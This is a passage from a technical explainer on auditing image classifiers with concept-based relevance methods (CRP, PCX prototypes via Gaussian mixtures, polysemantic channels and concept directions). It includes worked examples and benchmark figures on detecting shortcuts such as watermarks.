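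CRP's advantage has several possible causes. Its explanations included four channel maps, example images and a suggested text label for each concept. The researchers generated the labels with software called MILAN and corrected them where they thought it necessary. A label could have pointed people to the border even if the maps did not. The study compared complete explanations, so it did not measure how much each part contributed. The participants also knew which artefact to look for, whereas an auditor usually does not. Even with CRP, they wrongly blamed the border in about 27 per cent of the cases where it had no influence.

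### Comparing predictions by their concepts

The channel totals of a whole class can be clustered in much the same way as pixel maps. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, call their version Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). Each image becomes a vector with one relevance value per channel, and a Gaussian mixture model describes the vectors of a class as several overlapping groups:

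p(v) = λ₁N(v; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(v; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

N is the bell-shaped normal distribution. Each group has a share λ of the class, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each channel varies and which channels vary together. The mean is the group's prototype. It is not an image, so the auditor looks at the training image closest to it.

Take the horse picture with channel relevances of 6, 3 and 1 for fur, letters and grass. Suppose the only group has a mean of 8, 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 1, and that the channels vary independently. The differences from the mean are −2, 3 and −1, or −1, 6 and −1 standard deviations. The log-likelihood is lower than at the mean by half the sum of their squares:

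½ × (1 + 36 + 1) = 19

The prediction is very unusual, and the differences show why: the model relied far more on letters than it normally does for horses.

If a fifth of the training pictures contain the tag, however, those pictures may form a second group with a mean close to 6, 3 and 1, and the same picture would then count as ordinary. A high likelihood only means that the model is using a familiar strategy, so the auditor has to inspect the prototypes as well as the outliers.

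Dreyer and colleagues found shortcuts both in prototypes and among outliers. In ImageNet's "carton" class, the prototype's most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark across the picture. Pictures of cats in cartons first appeared as a cluster of outliers, and got their own prototype when the researchers increased the number of groups. They also found wrong labels through other prototypes, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car".

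#### Which relevance values to use

Dreyer and colleagues tested different ways of computing the vectors on 20 ImageNet classes. In one test, they fitted eight prototypes to eight related animal classes and measured how often new images were matched correctly, where guessing would give 12.5 per cent. In another, they measured how well the likelihood separated a class from its relatives, with 50 as the chance level. The numbers are for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, averaged over several layers:

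| Vector | Correct matches (%) | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 |
| Gradient times input | 56.2, 66.3, 50.8 | 70.4, 78.3, 72.9 |
| LRP, composite | 42.3, 56.5, 50.2 | 65.6, 73.3, 68.2 |
| Mean activation | 24.8, 41.6, 36.1 | 55.8, 60.8, 60.2 |

Relevance separates the classes much better than activation does. The epsilon rule barely differs from gradient times input on the two ReLU networks, as expected, since the two methods are nearly equivalent there. It does much better than gradient times input on EfficientNet, which uses a different activation function. The composite does worse than the epsilon rule throughout. An auditor may therefore want a composite for readable pixel maps and the epsilon rule for channel vectors.

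PCX also detected images from unrelated datasets well. For networks trained on bird species, it averaged a score of 98.0, against 92.0 for a standard method based on softmax probabilities. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, another existing method did slightly better. These results are little evidence of how well PCX finds shortcuts, because a photograph of a room differs much more from a bird picture than one horse picture differs from another.

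Small groups remain difficult to model. A covariance matrix for 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 13 pictures with an artefact. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with little data. Using more groups describes the class in finer detail, but the prototypes then vary more between subsets of the data.

#### When an artefact changes position

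Because channel totals ignore position, PCX should be able to group pictures that share a watermark in varying positions, which SpRAy on pixel maps would miss. This works only if some channel responds to the watermark wherever it appears. Ignoring position can also hide an artefact. A channel for uniformly blue areas may respond to both the sky and blue padding at the border, and its total does not distinguish between them. Pixel maps do, so it makes sense to cluster both channel totals and pixel maps. According to Anders and colleagues, CoRelAy can build PCX pipelines as well as SpRAy. In the earlier SpRAy code, the auditor could pass in the channel vectors and replace `PoolMaps` with a step that only normalises them.

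### Channels with several meanings

Channel 350 responds to both cars and coarse patterns such as reptile scales, although the analysis so far treats each channel as one concept. Channel 361 helps the model recognise watermarks, a puma's whiskers and spider webs, so its high relevance does not by itself show that the model used a watermark. Switching the channel off could also harm predictions that use it legitimately.

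Choosing examples separately for each class makes such uses easier to recognise. One channel's top classes, "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen", seem unrelated, but the examples show red berries, red stripes and red combs. The method doesn't always help. For a picture of a koala, several of the most relevant channels pointed to the face, but the CRP researchers could not say clearly what those channels represented.

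Several channels can also appear to encode the same concept. In a VGG-16, four channels responded to buttons and keys. For "remote control", the two that favoured round buttons had positive relevance and the one that favoured keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were largely reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but a lot for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the channels because they activate together would hide these differences.

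One response is to describe a concept as a direction, meaning a combination of channels. Suppose two channels have activations of 5 and 3, and that one concept raises both equally while another raises the first and lowers the second. The activations then consist of 4 units of the first concept and 1 of the second:

(5, 3) = 4 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

If the channels have relevances of 5 and 1.5, each unit of activation has a relevance of 1 in the first channel and 0.5 in the second. The first concept gets 4 × (1 + 0.5) = 6 and the second gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The total is still 6.5, but nearly all of it now goes to the first concept.

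The auditor still has to find suitable directions. The 2022 paper *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* searches for subspaces, which are sets of directions. Non-negative matrix factorisation is another option, though it reproduces the activations only approximately. Dreyer and colleagues use single channels in their experiments because these are simple and reproduce the activations exactly. They consider it an open question which directions people would find easiest to interpret.
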